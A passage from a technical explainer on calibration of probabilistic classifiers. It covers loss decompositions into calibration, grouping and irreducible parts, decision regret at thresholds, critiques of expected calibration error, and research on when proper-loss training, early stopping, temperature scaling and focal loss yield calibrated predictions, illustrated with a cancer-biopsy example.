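Most of the loss is irreducible under either score. About two-thirds of the loss that a better model could remove comes from grouping, and correcting the two numbers 20% and 80% cannot reduce the grouping loss.

The split originally had two parts, calibration and refinement. Masnadi-Shirazi (2013), in *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers*, traces it to Murphy's 1972 work on the Brier score and to DeGroot and Fienberg, who extended it to every proper loss a decade later. Refinement, E[M(c)], is the sum of grouping loss and irreducible loss, and it is the loss that would remain after perfect recalibration. It depends only on which cases share a prediction, so replacing 20% and 80% with any other two distinct numbers would leave it unchanged.

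Masnadi-Shirazi argues that two forecasters with the same data cannot differ in refinement, and that only new kinds of data can improve it. The argument depends on the assumption that different inputs always lead to different predictions, which rules out grouping loss. The model in the example violates this assumption because it gives men with and without a family history the same prediction. Better use of data the hospital already has could improve the model's refinement.

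Tasche (2021), in *Calibrating sufficiently*, proves the three-part split for the Brier score and credits Kull and Flach with introducing the term "grouping loss" in 2014. He describes grouping loss as a gap between the information in the inputs and the information that survives in the prediction. The gap closes if the predictions rank all cases in the same order as their true probabilities, with ties only where the true probabilities tie. Recalibration can then recover η exactly, however wrong the original numbers were. Irreducible loss is irreducible only for a given set of inputs, and a new blood test could lower it. (Terms vary between papers. Tasche uses "refinement loss" for the irreducible part alone and "calibration loss" for the other two parts together.)

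On real data, nobody knows c(q) or η. Ferrer and Ramos point out a problem with estimating the split directly from a test set. If every case has a slightly different prediction, the observed frequency at each prediction is either 0 or 1. The refinement then appears to be zero, as if the model discriminated perfectly, and all the loss appears to come from miscalibration. They recommend fitting a recalibration on separate data and measuring how much the average loss falls. A poor recalibration method will underestimate the calibration loss, but the measured drop is still the improvement a developer would get from that method.

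### The same split for the cost of decisions

The threshold cost L_t is a proper loss, so its expected value splits in the same way. Perez-Lebel and colleagues derive this decomposition and study its terms. The calibration loss becomes the calibration regret, the grouping loss becomes the grouping regret, and their sum is the total regret.

To find the calibration regret, consider all the men with prediction q. A biopsy costs t · (1 − c) per man on average, and sending a man home costs (1 − t) · c. The difference is c − t, so choosing the wrong action for these men costs |c − t| each. A doctor who trusts the prediction makes this mistake only if q and c are on opposite sides of the threshold. Therefore

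calibration regret at q = |c(q) − t| if exactly one of q and c(q) is at least t, and 0 otherwise.

If the costs do not add up to 1, the regret is multiplied by their sum. The formula contains the distance from c to the threshold, not from c to q, so even a large error causes no regret if it leaves the decision unchanged.

The table applies the split to the 1,000 men at five thresholds. Regrets are averages over all of them.

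| t | Biopsies using q | Biopsies using c(q) | Biopsies using η | Calibration regret | Grouping regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 750 | 0 | 0.0125 |
| 0.25 | 500 | 1,000 | 750 | 0.025 | 0.0375 |
| 0.40 | 500 | 500 | 750 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 0.60 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0.025 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.4, the doctor sends home the 250 men with a family history, whose true risk is 50%. The regret is 0.1 for each of them, or 0.025 per man averaged over the whole group. Recalibration would raise their prediction from 20% to 30%, which is still below the threshold, so all of the regret comes from grouping.

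At a threshold of 0.25, recalibration does change the decision. The men with a prediction of 20% have a cancer rate of 30%, so as a group they should have biopsies, and sending them home instead adds an average of 0.05 regret per man. But after recalibration, the 250 men in the group with a true risk of only 10% have biopsies they should not have, and each of these adds 0.15 regret. Recalibration removes 0.025 of the regret and leaves 0.0375.

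By the mixture theorem, the Brier score is the integral of the threshold costs over all thresholds, with a weight of 2 at each. The calibration regret therefore contributes 0.01 to the score, and the grouping regret contributes 0.02. The Brier score penalises the miscalibration whichever threshold is used for decisions, but the calibration regret is positive only for thresholds between 0.2 and 0.3 and between 0.7 and 0.8, which make up one-fifth of the possible thresholds.

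### The best decision from the prediction alone

A doctor who sees only q must treat all men with the same q the same way. The average cost of each action for those men depends only on c(q), so the best rule is to act when c(q) ≥ t. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that no other rule based on q alone has a lower expected cost. Ferrer and Ramos reach the same conclusion for any number of classes and actions. To do better, the doctor would have to look at the inputs again, for example by asking about family history.

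The hospital can sometimes get the same decisions by moving the threshold instead of recalibrating the predictions. If c(q) never falls as q rises, the hospital should act on every prediction at or above the lowest q for which c(q) ≥ t. In the example, a doctor with a threshold of 0.25 would lower it to 0.2 and order the same biopsies as after recalibration.

Moving the threshold fails if the calibration curve decreases anywhere. Suppose cancer occurs in 60% of men with a prediction of 0.3, 20% of those at 0.5, and 90% of those at 0.8. At t = 0.4, the men at 0.3 and 0.8 should have biopsies and the men at 0.5 should not, but any single cut-off that includes the men at 0.3 also includes those at 0.5. Moving the threshold also takes no less work than recalibration, because both require an estimate of the calibration curve. The new cut-off suits only one set of costs, while recalibrated probabilities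 can be used with any.

### How much regret grouping can cause

Grouping regret is harder to measure because it depends on how the unknown true probabilities are spread around c. Perez-Lebel and colleagues bound it from above and below using only c, t and V, the variance of the true probabilities among cases with a given prediction.

The bounds have a short derivation. Compared with sending a man home, a biopsy saves η − t on average. A doctor who knows η orders the biopsy only when this is positive, and so saves (η − t)⁺, meaning η − t or zero, whichever is larger. A doctor who knows only c saves (c − t)⁺. The grouping regret G is the difference:

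G = E[(η − t)⁺] − (c − t)⁺ = ½ · (E|η − t| − |c − t|),

with the averages taken over the cases that share a prediction. An average distance is never more than the root-mean-square distance, which here is √(V + (c − t)²). This gives the upper bound

G ≤ ½ · (√(V + (c − t)²) − |c − t|).

For the lower bound, note that (η − t)⁺ is at least η(η − t) for any η between 0 and 1. Averaging this inequality and subtracting (c − t)⁺ gives

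G ≥ V − V_min, where V_min = c(t − c) if c < t, and (1 − c)(c − t) if c ≥ t.

V_min is the largest variance possible without any regret. For example, with c = 0.3 and t = 0.4, a quarter of the men could have a true risk of 0 and the rest a true risk of 0.4. The variance would be 0.03, but sending everyone home would still be optimal. If the variance is above 0.03, some men must have a true risk above 0.4, and sending them home is the wrong decision.

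For the men in the example with a prediction of 20%, c = 0.3 and V = 0.04.

| t | Lower bound | Actual grouping regret per man | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.075 | 0.078 |
| 0.30 | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.40 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

The actual regret is close to the upper bound because the true risks take only two values, one on each side of the threshold. Other distributions with the same mean and variance would cause less regret.

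Both bounds are highest when c equals t, where the regret lies between V and ½√V. Miscalibration adds almost no loss there, because |c − t| is close to zero and the two actions are almost equally good for the group as a whole. When c is farther from t, a prediction on the wrong side of the threshold adds a large loss, and a moderate spread in the true risks matters less. Recalibration therefore helps most when c is far from the threshold, and better discrimination helps most when c is close to it.

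### When recalibration is enough

Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested whether estimates of the two regrets can predict how much a model will gain from further work. They used six pre-trained language models that detect hate speech, fourteen datasets, and eleven decision thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99. Different platforms could reasonably choose different thresholds, because missing hate speech harms a platform's reputation, while removing harmless posts loses it content and users.

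They estimated the calibration curve by sorting the predictions into 15 bins with equal numbers of predictions. They estimated the grouping loss by using a decision tree to divide the texts in each bin into at most five regions, then measuring how much the rate of hate speech varied between regions. This method misses any variation within a region, so it underestimates the loss. Their estimate of the grouping regret is the midpoint between the two bounds.

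They then applied nine methods to improve the models. Five were recalibration methods, including isotonic regression, which fits the best non-decreasing curve from predictions to outcomes. The other four also used the text: retraining the network's last layer, two kinds of "stacking" (training a second model on the text representation and the first model's prediction), and the team's own correction, which replaces each prediction with the rate of hate speech among texts in the same bin and region. In the cancer example, splitting by family history would replace the 20% prediction with 10% and 50% and remove all of the grouping loss.

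| Gain in decision quality | Estimate used to predict it | r² | r² of standard metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotonic regression over the original model | Calibration regret | 0.88 | Very low for calibration errors |
| The four text-based methods over isotonic regression | Grouping regret | About 0.5 | At most 0.1 |
| Retraining the last layer over the original model | Sum of both regrets | 0.83 | At most 0.2 |

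r² is the share of the variation in the gains that the estimate accounts for. The standard metrics included the Brier score, the AUC and several measures of calibration error. The comparison favours the regret estimates because they take the threshold into account, whereas a model's Brier score on a dataset is the same at all eleven thresholds. The result for isotonic regression also follows partly from the method, since isotonic regression and the estimate of calibration regret both depend on an estimated calibration curve. Although the correlation for grouping regret is weaker, that result is more informative because it shows that a measurement made before any retraining can help predict whether retraining will be worthwhile.

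Isotonic regression improved decisions more than the other four recalibration methods, including more elaborate ones, and was at least ten times faster. Retraining the last layer and stacking both gave larger gains than any recalibration method, but stacking with boosted trees took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression. The study's correction took less computing time than stacking but improved decisions less.

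Perez-Lebel and colleagues turn these findings into a procedure. A developer first estimates both regrets at the threshold used for the decision. If most of the regret comes from miscalibration, recalibration is enough. If most of it comes from grouping, the developer weighs the possible gain against the time and compute needed for further training. If both regrets are small and the decisions are still not good enough, the remaining loss can't be reduced without more informative inputs. The evidence for this procedure comes from one kind of task. The retraining also changed only the last layer, so full retraining could bring larger gains.

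### The dispute over calibration metrics

Many machine learning papers report a calibration metric as evidence that a model's probabilities are trustworthy. The most common is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins, takes the absolute difference between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its number of cases. The model in the cancer example has an ECE of 0.1.

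Ferrer and Ramos argue that developers should use calibration metrics only to check whether a model needs recalibration. Developers should then compare models by the expected value of a proper loss, which measures calibration and discrimination together. Reporting calibration error alongside accuracy is not enough to choose a model, because one model may have lower calibration error and another higher accuracy, and nothing determines how to trade them off.

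One of their comparisons is between two image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They divide each log-loss by that of a forecaster who knows only the class frequencies, so a classifier that scores 1 does no better than predicting those frequencies for every image. A recalibrated ResNet-20 network had a normalised log-loss of 0.101 and an ECE of 0.8 percentage points. An uncalibrated RepVGG network had a lower normalised log-loss, 0.092, but a higher ECE, 3.2 points. The RepVGG network also had lower decision costs under all three cost matrices in the study, so choosing the model with the lower ECE would have led to worse decisions.

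ECE can also be a misleading measure of how serious a calibration problem is. One system in the study estimates the probability that two voice recordings come from the same speaker. Its normalised log-loss was 1.966, much worse than ignoring the recordings, and recalibration reduced it to 0.008. Almost all of the loss came from miscalibration, yet the ECE was only 8.6 points. A language model that classified film reviews had an ECE of 34.8 points, but recalibration removed only 62% of its loss. With more than two classes, the usual version of ECE uses only the highest probability in each prediction, so it can miss errors in the others.

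*Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result against using ECE to rank models. A metric is "decision-aligned" if, for some weighting of the possible decisions, it always ranks sets of predictions in the same order as their average decision cost, including ties. For yes-or-no decisions, log-loss and the Brier score meet this condition with the weight functions from the previous section, but ECE does not meet it under any weighting of the thresholds.

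The proof uses the fact that the total decision cost at any threshold is a sum with one term per case, and so is a weighted average of these totals over thresholds. Whether changing one man's prediction reduces the cost therefore cannot depend on the other men's predictions, but whether it reduces the ECE can. Suppose one man has cancer, another does not, and both have a prediction of 0.5. The ECE is 0, because half of the men with this prediction have cancer. Raising the first man's prediction to 0.9 moves it towards the truth but increases the ECE to 0.3. If the healthy man's prediction had been 0.1, the same change would have reduced the ECE from 0.3 to 0.1.

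If a hospital has a fixed number of biopsy appointments and gives them to the men with the highest predictions, each man's treatment depends on the other men's predictions as well as his own. In the same paper, Schneider and colleagues prove that log-loss, the Brier score, accuracy and ECE are not decision-aligned for this kind of selection.

Their experiments support the theory less firmly than the proofs do. In one, they ranked forecasting models by the profit of a wind farm that must bid a day ahead to sell electricity, then compared this ranking with the rankings from various metrics. On a scale from −1 (complete reversal) to 1 (perfect agreement), the median was −0.24 for ECE and −0.16 for log-loss. The metrics they built from decision costs did best, but their median was only 0.16, and the range across repeated tests included negative values.

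Calibration can still matter to the people who use the probabilities. A doctor, for example, may take each prediction at face value and apply a threshold that the developer does not know. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that the calibration regret is zero at every threshold if and only if c(q) = q for every prediction. If the model is calibrated, no doctor could make better decisions by adjusting its predictions, however they weigh a biopsy against a missed cancer.

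A model can have a lower expected loss than a base-rate forecast and still lead to worse decisions. In the cancer example, half of the men have cancer, so a forecaster who gave everyone a 50% risk would have a Brier score of 0.25 and a log-loss of 0.693. The model does better on both, at 0.22 and 0.639. At a threshold of 0.25, however, following the model has an average cost of 0.15 per man, while ordering a biopsy for everyone has an average cost of 0.125. This cannot happen with a calibrated model, because the minimum expected cost is a concave function of the probability, so acting on calibrated predictions never has a higher average cost than acting on the base rate.

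ECE has some value as an upper limit on calibration regret. When the costs add up to 1, a prediction causes calibration regret only if the threshold lies between q and c, and the regret is at most |c − q|. If each bin also contains a single prediction value, the average calibration regret at any threshold is therefore no greater than the ECE. In the example, the ECE is 0.1 and the highest calibration regret at any threshold is 0.05. Users can't rank two models by this limit, but they can use it to see how much they could lose on average by trusting the predicted probabilities.

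Ferrer and Ramos give reasonable advice for developers, who can recalibrate the model or, if they know the costs, measure the decision cost directly. The advice is less helpful to a patient who reads a risk on a printed report and has no outcome data to correct it with. Someone therefore has to check calibration before the report goes out, even if the model had the best log-loss.

The guarantee covers only people who know nothing beyond the prediction. In the example, a man with a family history would get a recalibrated prediction of 30%. That is the average risk among men with that prediction, but his own risk is 50%. If his threshold for having a biopsy is 40%, he will decline one that he should have had.

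## When training on a proper loss produces calibrated probabilities

Minimising a strictly proper loss gives calibrated predictions if the model can match the true probabilities. If it cannot, even the model with the lowest loss in its family may give uncalibrated predictions. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that minimising log-loss does not in general make logistic regression well calibrated, contrary to the scikit-learn user guide, which says logistic regression is well calibrated by default because it minimises log-loss directly.

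### A miscalibrated logistic regression

Their counterexample has one input, x, and two equally common classes. In class 0, x is spread evenly between −3 and 1, and in class 1 it is spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of class 1 is therefore 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, where the classes overlap, and 1 above 1.

Logistic regression has to fit these two steps with a single S-shaped curve, q = 1/(1 + e^(−(a + bx))). The expected log-loss is lowest at a = 0 and b ≈ 1.45.

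| Input x | True probability η | Prediction q |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0.05 |
| −0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.95 |

Class 1 occurs in only half of the cases predicted at 75%, and also in half of those predicted at 25%. On average, the prediction differs from the true probability by about 12 percentage points. If x were a blood test and class 1 were cancer, a doctor using a threshold of 0.4 would send home 18% of all patients despite their true risk of 50%.

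The family contains a perfectly calibrated model, with b = 0, which predicts the base rate of 0.5 for every input. But its log-loss is 0.693, compared with 0.424 for the miscalibrated model, so training favors the miscalibrated model, which discriminates much better. The true probabilities would have a log-loss of 0.347. The miscalibrated model gives no two inputs the same prediction, so it has no grouping loss, and the whole difference between 0.424 and 0.347 comes from miscalibration.

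Minimising log-loss still guarantees a weaker property than calibration. The slope of the log-loss with respect to the score a + bx is q − y, the prediction minus the label, so at the best a and b, y − q and (y − q) · x both average zero. The first condition means that the average prediction matches the base rate. Calibration requires the errors to average zero at every value of q, and fitting two parameters is not enough to ensure that.

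### An exact condition

Błasiok and colleagues give a condition that separates the two cases. Let g be any function that replaces each prediction q with another probability g(q). For a strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no such function lowers its expected loss:

E[L(y, q)] ≤ E[L(y, g(q))] for every g.

This is because the best relabelling replaces each q with the observed rate c(q), which removes exactly the calibration loss described in the previous section. If the training loss is strictly proper, the calibration loss is zero only if the model is calibrated.

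In the counterexample, the best relabelling changes predictions below 0.19 to 0, those between 0.19 and 0.81 to 0.5, and those above 0.81 to 1. Logistic regression cannot relabel its predictions this way, because changing a and b only shifts and stretches the curve. A decision tree sorts cases into groups and gives each group one probability, so training can make this change by adjusting each probability separately. A tree with the lowest expected loss is therefore calibrated, even if its groups are badly chosen and its discrimination is poor.

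### Measuring the distance from calibration

A neural network has little chance of meeting the exact condition, because g may jump arbitrarily from one prediction to the next. Błasiok and colleagues therefore allow only gradual corrections. Their post-processing gap is the largest reduction in the Brier score that such a correction can achieve:

pGap = E[(y − q)²] − min over g of E[(y − g(q))²].

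Here g(q) must stay between 0 and 1, and the correction g(q) − q must be 1-Lipschitz, meaning that the corrections for any two predictions differ by no more than the predictions do.

The smooth calibration error measures miscalibration directly:

smCE = max over h of E[(y − q) · h(q)],

where h takes values between −1 and 1 and is also 1-Lipschitz. If the model is calibrated, the errors y − q average zero at every prediction, so smCE is zero. It is large if the errors lean the same way over a whole range of predictions.

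Even a tiny improvement in predictions can make the ECE jump. Suppose half of the patients have cancer and a model gives everyone a probability of 0.5. If the model instead gives 0.51 to those with cancer and 0.49 to the rest, and each value has its own bin, the ECE jumps from 0 to 0.49. The smooth calibration error rises only to 0.0049.

The two new quantities bound each other:

smCE² ≤ pGap ≤ 2 · smCE.

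Both inequalities follow from expanding a square. Correcting q by an amount h(q) changes the Brier score to

E[(y − q)²] − 2 · E[(y − q) · h(q)] + E[h(q)²].

The middle term can lower the score by at most 2 · smCE, and the last term can only raise it, which proves the upper bound. For the lower bound, let h be any permitted function and let β = E[(y − q) · h(q)]. Adding β · h(q) to q lowers the score by at least 2β² − β² = β², because h² is at most 1. If a corrected value falls outside [0, 1], moving it to the nearest endpoint cannot raise the score. The largest possible β is smCE, so the score can be lowered by at least smCE².

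The cancer model of the previous section predicted 20% and 80% where the actual rates were 30% and 70%. Its post-processing gap is 0.01 and its smooth calibration error (smCE) is 0.03, so the theorem gives 0.0009 ≤ 0.01 ≤ 0.06. Neither bound can be tightened in general. A model that predicts 0.6 for everyone when half of them have cancer has an smCE of 0.1 and a gap of exactly 0.01, which equals the lower bound. The model with predictions of 0.49 and 0.51 has a gap of 0.0097, which is almost twice its smCE and therefore close to the upper bound.

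Log-loss needs a different correction. If the true risks are 10% and 90% and the predictions are almost 0 and almost 1, smCE is only about 0.05, but the log-loss that a correction could remove grows without limit as the predictions approach 0 and 1. Błasiok and colleagues therefore correct the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), by at most 4 in either direction. They redefine smCE to match and prove that 2 · smCE² ≤ pGap ≤ 4 · smCE. The redefined error is never smaller than the original, so a small pGap still guarantees good calibration in the ordinary sense.

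### Why large networks may be calibrated

A few extra layers let a network apply any gradual correction to its own output. If such a correction would noticeably lower the loss on new cases, further training or an extra layer should already have produced it. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that this is why many recent networks are well calibrated without recalibration, although their predictions are far from the true probabilities.

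A version of the argument can be proved under stronger assumptions. Suppose training minimises the expected Brier score plus a penalty of λ for each layer, and one extra layer can make any gradual correction to the network's predictions. If a correction could lower the Brier score by more than λ, adding the layer would lower the penalised loss, so the network that minimises this loss has a post-processing gap of at most λ. Its smooth calibration error is then at most √λ, or 0.01 for λ = 0.0001.

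The argument concerns the loss on new cases, but training lowers the loss on the training data. This may explain why image classifiers from around 2017 were badly calibrated. Developers trained them until they fitted small datasets perfectly, which left a large gap between the two losses. Models trained on very large datasets are less prone to this gap. As Błasiok and colleagues acknowledge, the argument is still a heuristic for real networks, because nobody has proved that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, finds the required minimum. Their theorems also cover only two classes.

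### A guarantee for regularised training

Developers have a limited sample and rarely penalise the number of layers. A more common choice is L2 regularisation, which adds λ times the squared size of the model to the average training loss. (In the simplest case, the size is the length of the vector of weights.) Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, prove that after training with the Brier score,

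smCE on the training data ≤ √(λ + e),

where e is how far above its minimum the optimiser left the penalised loss. The proof follows the same logic as the argument about layers. It assumes that no model in the family has a size above 1, and that the family contains every gradual correction of every model in it.

The second assumption is restrictive. Fujisawa and Futami check it for kernel methods, which predict from a weighted sum of a new case's similarities to the training cases. It holds for the Laplace kernel, where similarity falls off as e^(−|x − x′|), if there is only one input. It fails for the Laplace kernel with several inputs and for the popular Gaussian kernel with any number of inputs. The one-input case is still useful because recalibration has only one input, the original model's score. For the other kernels, they prove a weaker bound that doesn't require the assumption.

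On new cases, the guarantee also depends on the sample size n. For the one-input Laplace kernel, with perfect optimisation, the bound is √λ + 30/√(nλ) plus a small term that allows for an unrepresentative sample. A stronger penalty (larger λ) raises the first term and lowers the second. With 10,000 cases, no choice of λ brings the bound below 1, the highest value smCE can take, and with a million cases the lowest bound is about 0.35. The theorem therefore shows how the error depends on λ and n, but its bound is too loose to guarantee good calibration for a model trained on a sample of ordinary size.

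The experiments agree with its direction. Fujisawa and Futami recalibrated small neural networks on two image datasets, and smCE fell as they added recalibration data. On simulated data, kernel regression with the Brier score had its lowest smCE at a moderate λ. With log-loss and an extremely strong penalty, smCE approached zero, but only because every prediction had collapsed to the base rate.

### Calibration and discrimination improve at different speeds

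Training a network on a smaller dataset usually takes many passes over the data, called epochs. Developers often keep the version from the epoch with the lowest loss on a separate validation set, which is called early stopping. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that this version is a compromise, because validation loss is the sum of calibration loss and refinement loss, and the two reach their lowest points at different epochs.

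In deep learning, a network typically comes to separate the training cases almost perfectly. From then on, it can lower its training loss mainly by moving its predictions closer to 0 and 1. It still makes mistakes on new cases, so these predictions are overconfident and the calibration loss rises. The refinement loss may keep falling, however, because the network is still learning to tell the classes apart. In that case, stopping when the sum of the two losses is lowest gives up some of this later learning to avoid overconfidence that recalibration could have removed.

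A linear model shows why calibration and refinement need not improve together. Berta and colleagues study two classes whose inputs follow normal distributions with the same spread and different centres. In logistic regression, the direction of the weight vector alone determines how well the model discriminates, while its length determines how extreme the predictions are. For every direction that does better than chance, one length gives perfect calibration, but training can easily end with a different length. When they varied the strength of L2 regularisation in this setting, calibration and refinement were best at different strengths. Choosing the strength by refinement and then recalibrating lowered the log-loss by 2% in one worked example and by up to 25% in others. Calibration peaked first when most input features were about equally informative, as in image recognition. Refinement often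 peaked first when there were a few good features among many poor ones.

To remedy this, they choose the epoch by refinement loss and correct the calibration afterwards. Refinement loss is the loss left after the best possible relabelling, so they estimate it by recalibrating the model after every epoch and recording the remaining validation loss. Searching over all relabellings would overfit the validation set, so they use temperature scaling, which raises every predicted probability to the same positive power and rescales the results to add up to 1. Developers choose the power that gives the lowest loss on held-out data. A power below 1 makes the predictions less extreme without changing how the classes are ranked in each case.

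In the cancer model, multiplying the log-odds by 0.61 turns 20% into 30% and 80% into 70%, which is exactly the correction needed. In the logistic counterexample, temperature scaling does not help, because it only gives another logistic regression and training has already found the best one. If we estimated refinement loss here by the loss after temperature scaling, the estimate would include all of the miscalibration. Temperature scaling works to the extent that a model's main fault is being too confident, or not confident enough, in all its predictions.

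#### Results on images and tables

Berta and colleagues trained two image networks, ResNet-18 and WideResNet, ten times each on three datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (digits from house numbers). Each run lasted 300 epochs, with a tenth of the training data held out for validation. The table gives the average log-loss on test data. They applied temperature scaling to the final model in both columns, so the differences come only from the choice of epoch.

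| Dataset | Network | Epoch chosen by validation log-loss | Epoch chosen by log-loss after temperature scaling | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.161 | 0.154 | −4.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 0.123 | 0.120 | −2.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 1.015 | 0.983 | −3.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 0.798 | 0.771 | −3.4% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 0.120 | 0.119 | −0.8% |
| SVHN | WideResNet | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0 |

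The gain is clear on CIFAR-100, where the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. On CIFAR-10 they do overlap, and choosing the epoch by the ordinary Brier score gave almost the same log-loss as the new method. There was no gain on SVHN. The gain also depends on the measure. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-18's Brier score moved only from 0.367 to 0.366, and its accuracy fell from 73.2% to 73.0%. A user whose decisions do not depend on very small or very large probabilities might notice no difference.

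The tabular experiments covered 196 datasets with between 1,000 and 100,000 cases and three kinds of model: boosted decision trees, a simple neural network and a more refined one. They used the loss after temperature scaling to choose both the epoch and the best of 30 random training settings. This lowered the test log-loss on most of the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 cases, and the largest increases were much smaller than the largest reductions. On smaller datasets the results were too noisy to show which method was better. A dataset of 10,000 cases left 1,600 for validation, and with fewer than that, chance differences between epochs can easily be larger than real ones.

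Temperature scaling also gave a considerably lower log-loss than isotonic regression for boosted trees on these datasets. Perez-Lebel and colleagues had found isotonic regression the best recalibration method for hate-speech decisions. The two findings are compatible because the studies used different models and measures. Isotonic regression can output probabilities of exactly 0, and log-loss is infinite if an outcome given probability 0 occurs. Berta and colleagues smoothed its output to prevent this, but isotonic regression fits a curve with many steps, so it can still overfit where temperature scaling, which fits a single multiplier, would not.

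These results also limit the optimistic argument about large networks. A network trained for many passes over the same data can have a negligible post-processing gap on that data but a substantial one on new cases. Berta and colleagues cite recent studies in which pre-trained models were well calibrated at first but lost their calibration during fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset for a specific task.

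### Focal loss

If training makes a network overconfident, a loss that favours cautious predictions might offset the error. Focal loss does this, although researchers introduced it for data in which one class is rare. Let p be the probability that the model gave to the class that occurred. Focal loss multiplies the log-loss by a factor that shrinks as p rises:

L = −(1 − p)^γ · log p.

Focal loss equals log-loss when γ = 0. When γ = 2, the loss on a case with p = 0.9 is only 1% of its log-loss, so raising p further reduces the loss very little.

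Focal loss is not proper. With two classes and γ = 2, these predictions have the lowest expected loss:

| True probability | Best prediction under focal loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 0.85 |

A model with unlimited data and flexibility would therefore predict 69% where the truth is 90%. This distortion is close to temperature scaling with a multiplier of 0.37, since in each of the last three rows the predicted log-odds are about 37% of the true log-odds. *Aligning Training Loss to Evaluation Metrics in Deep Learning* (Komisarenko, 2026) explains the resemblance by splitting focal loss into two parts, a transformation of the predictions that closely resembles temperature scaling and a proper loss applied to the result. Training on focal loss thus amounts to sharpening the predictions and scoring the sharpened versions with a proper loss, but then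 giving the user the unsharpened ones.

On new cases, the underconfidence caused by the loss can offset the overconfidence caused by overfitting, and the predictions can end up better calibrated than those of a network trained on log-loss. How well the two cancel depends on γ, which the developer sets before training, when the amount of overfitting is still unknown. If there is little overfitting, the predictions remain underconfident. A man with a 10% risk of cancer would get a prediction of about 31%, and a doctor with a biopsy threshold of 20% would order a biopsy that the man's actual risk does not justify.

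Temperature scaling measures overconfidence on held-out data before correcting it, so it can either lower or raise the model's confidence. It may also make the choice of loss matter less. Berta and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Wang, Feng and Zhang that changing the training loss can improve a network's calibration before recalibration but not after it.

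## Why a decision-based loss and maximum likelihood can choose different models

If the family of models contains the true probabilities and the training data are unlimited, minimising log-loss, the Brier score or any other strictly proper loss gives the same model. A loss with all its weight at one threshold can have more than one minimiser, because any model that makes the right decisions at that threshold minimises it.

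Real training differs from this ideal because the sample is finite, so chance affects the fitted model, and because the model family usually doesn't contain the true probabilities. No method makes better use of a large sample than maximum likelihood when the family contains them, but when it doesn't, maximum likelihood can select a model that leads to worse decisions than another model in the family.

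### Why maximum likelihood uses data efficiently

Logistic regression computes each prediction qₙ from a score, the sum of the inputs xₙ times their coefficients. At the minimum, the average loss has zero slope with respect to every coefficient. A proper loss has slope −(y − q) · w(q) in the prediction, and the S-shaped curve has slope q(1 − q) in the score. The fitted model therefore satisfies

Σ (yₙ − qₙ) · w(qₙ) · qₙ(1 − qₙ) · xₙ = 0.

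In this estimating equation, the two middle factors determine how much each residual, yₙ − qₙ, counts. Log-loss has w(q) = 1/(q(1 − q)), so these factors cancel, leaving only the residuals and the inputs. The Brier score has a constant weight, so a residual at a prediction of 0.02 counts about a thirteenth as much as one at 0.5.

To see which weighting is best, suppose the model is correct and has a single unknown coefficient b. Let Dₙ be the rate at which qₙ changes with b, and let Vₙ = qₙ(1 − qₙ) be the variance of the outcome yₙ. In a large sample, the estimate of b has variance

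Σ wₙ² Dₙ² Vₙ / (Σ wₙ Dₙ²)², where wₙ = w(qₙ).

The numerator is the variance of the weighted residuals, and the denominator measures how strongly the equation responds to a change in b. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

(Σ wₙ Dₙ²)² ≤ (Σ wₙ² Dₙ² Vₙ) · (Σ Dₙ²/Vₙ),

so the variance is at least 1/Σ(Dₙ²/Vₙ) for every weight function. It equals this minimum when w is proportional to 1/V, which is the weight function of log-loss. The minimum is also the Cramér–Rao bound, a general limit on the precision of unbiased estimates, and maximum likelihood reaches it in large samples with several coefficients too.

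Suppose a screening programme has ten men at a 2% risk of cancer for every man at 30%. The model already has the correct difference in log-odds between the two groups, and only the overall level is unknown. Training on the Brier score then needs about 65% more men than training on log-loss to estimate the level equally well, because nearly half of the information about the level comes from the low-risk men, and the Brier score gives very little weight to their outcomes.

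A loss with all its weight at the doctor's threshold discards even more information. At a threshold of 0.2, raising a man's prediction from 2% to 19% changes no decision, so this loss stays the same whether or not he has cancer. In *Decision-Focused Learning*, a tutorial on training models for the decisions they inform, Liu (2026) explains that discarding this information is why models trained on decision cost learn more slowly when the model family is correct.

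Gupta and Huang (2024), in *Decision-Focused Learning with Directional Gradients*, cite a proof by Hu, Kallus and Mao that applies when the decision's cost is linear in the unknown quantity. It shows that if the model family contains the truth, regret falls to zero faster after least-squares training than after minimising the decision cost on the same data. The biopsy decision has this linear form, because ordering a biopsy instead of sending a man home changes the cost by t − y. So if the model is correct, even a doctor who will only ever use one threshold has no statistical reason to train on the decision cost.

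### Choosing between two imperfect models

Now suppose the family does not contain the true probabilities. Half of the men have a true risk of 2% and half have a true risk of 30%, the biopsy threshold is 20%, and the family contains only two models, A and B. Each excess loss in the table is a model's average loss over all the men minus the average loss of the true probabilities.

| | Low-risk group | High-risk group | Excess log-loss | Excess Brier score | Regret at t = 0.2 |
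|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True risk | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
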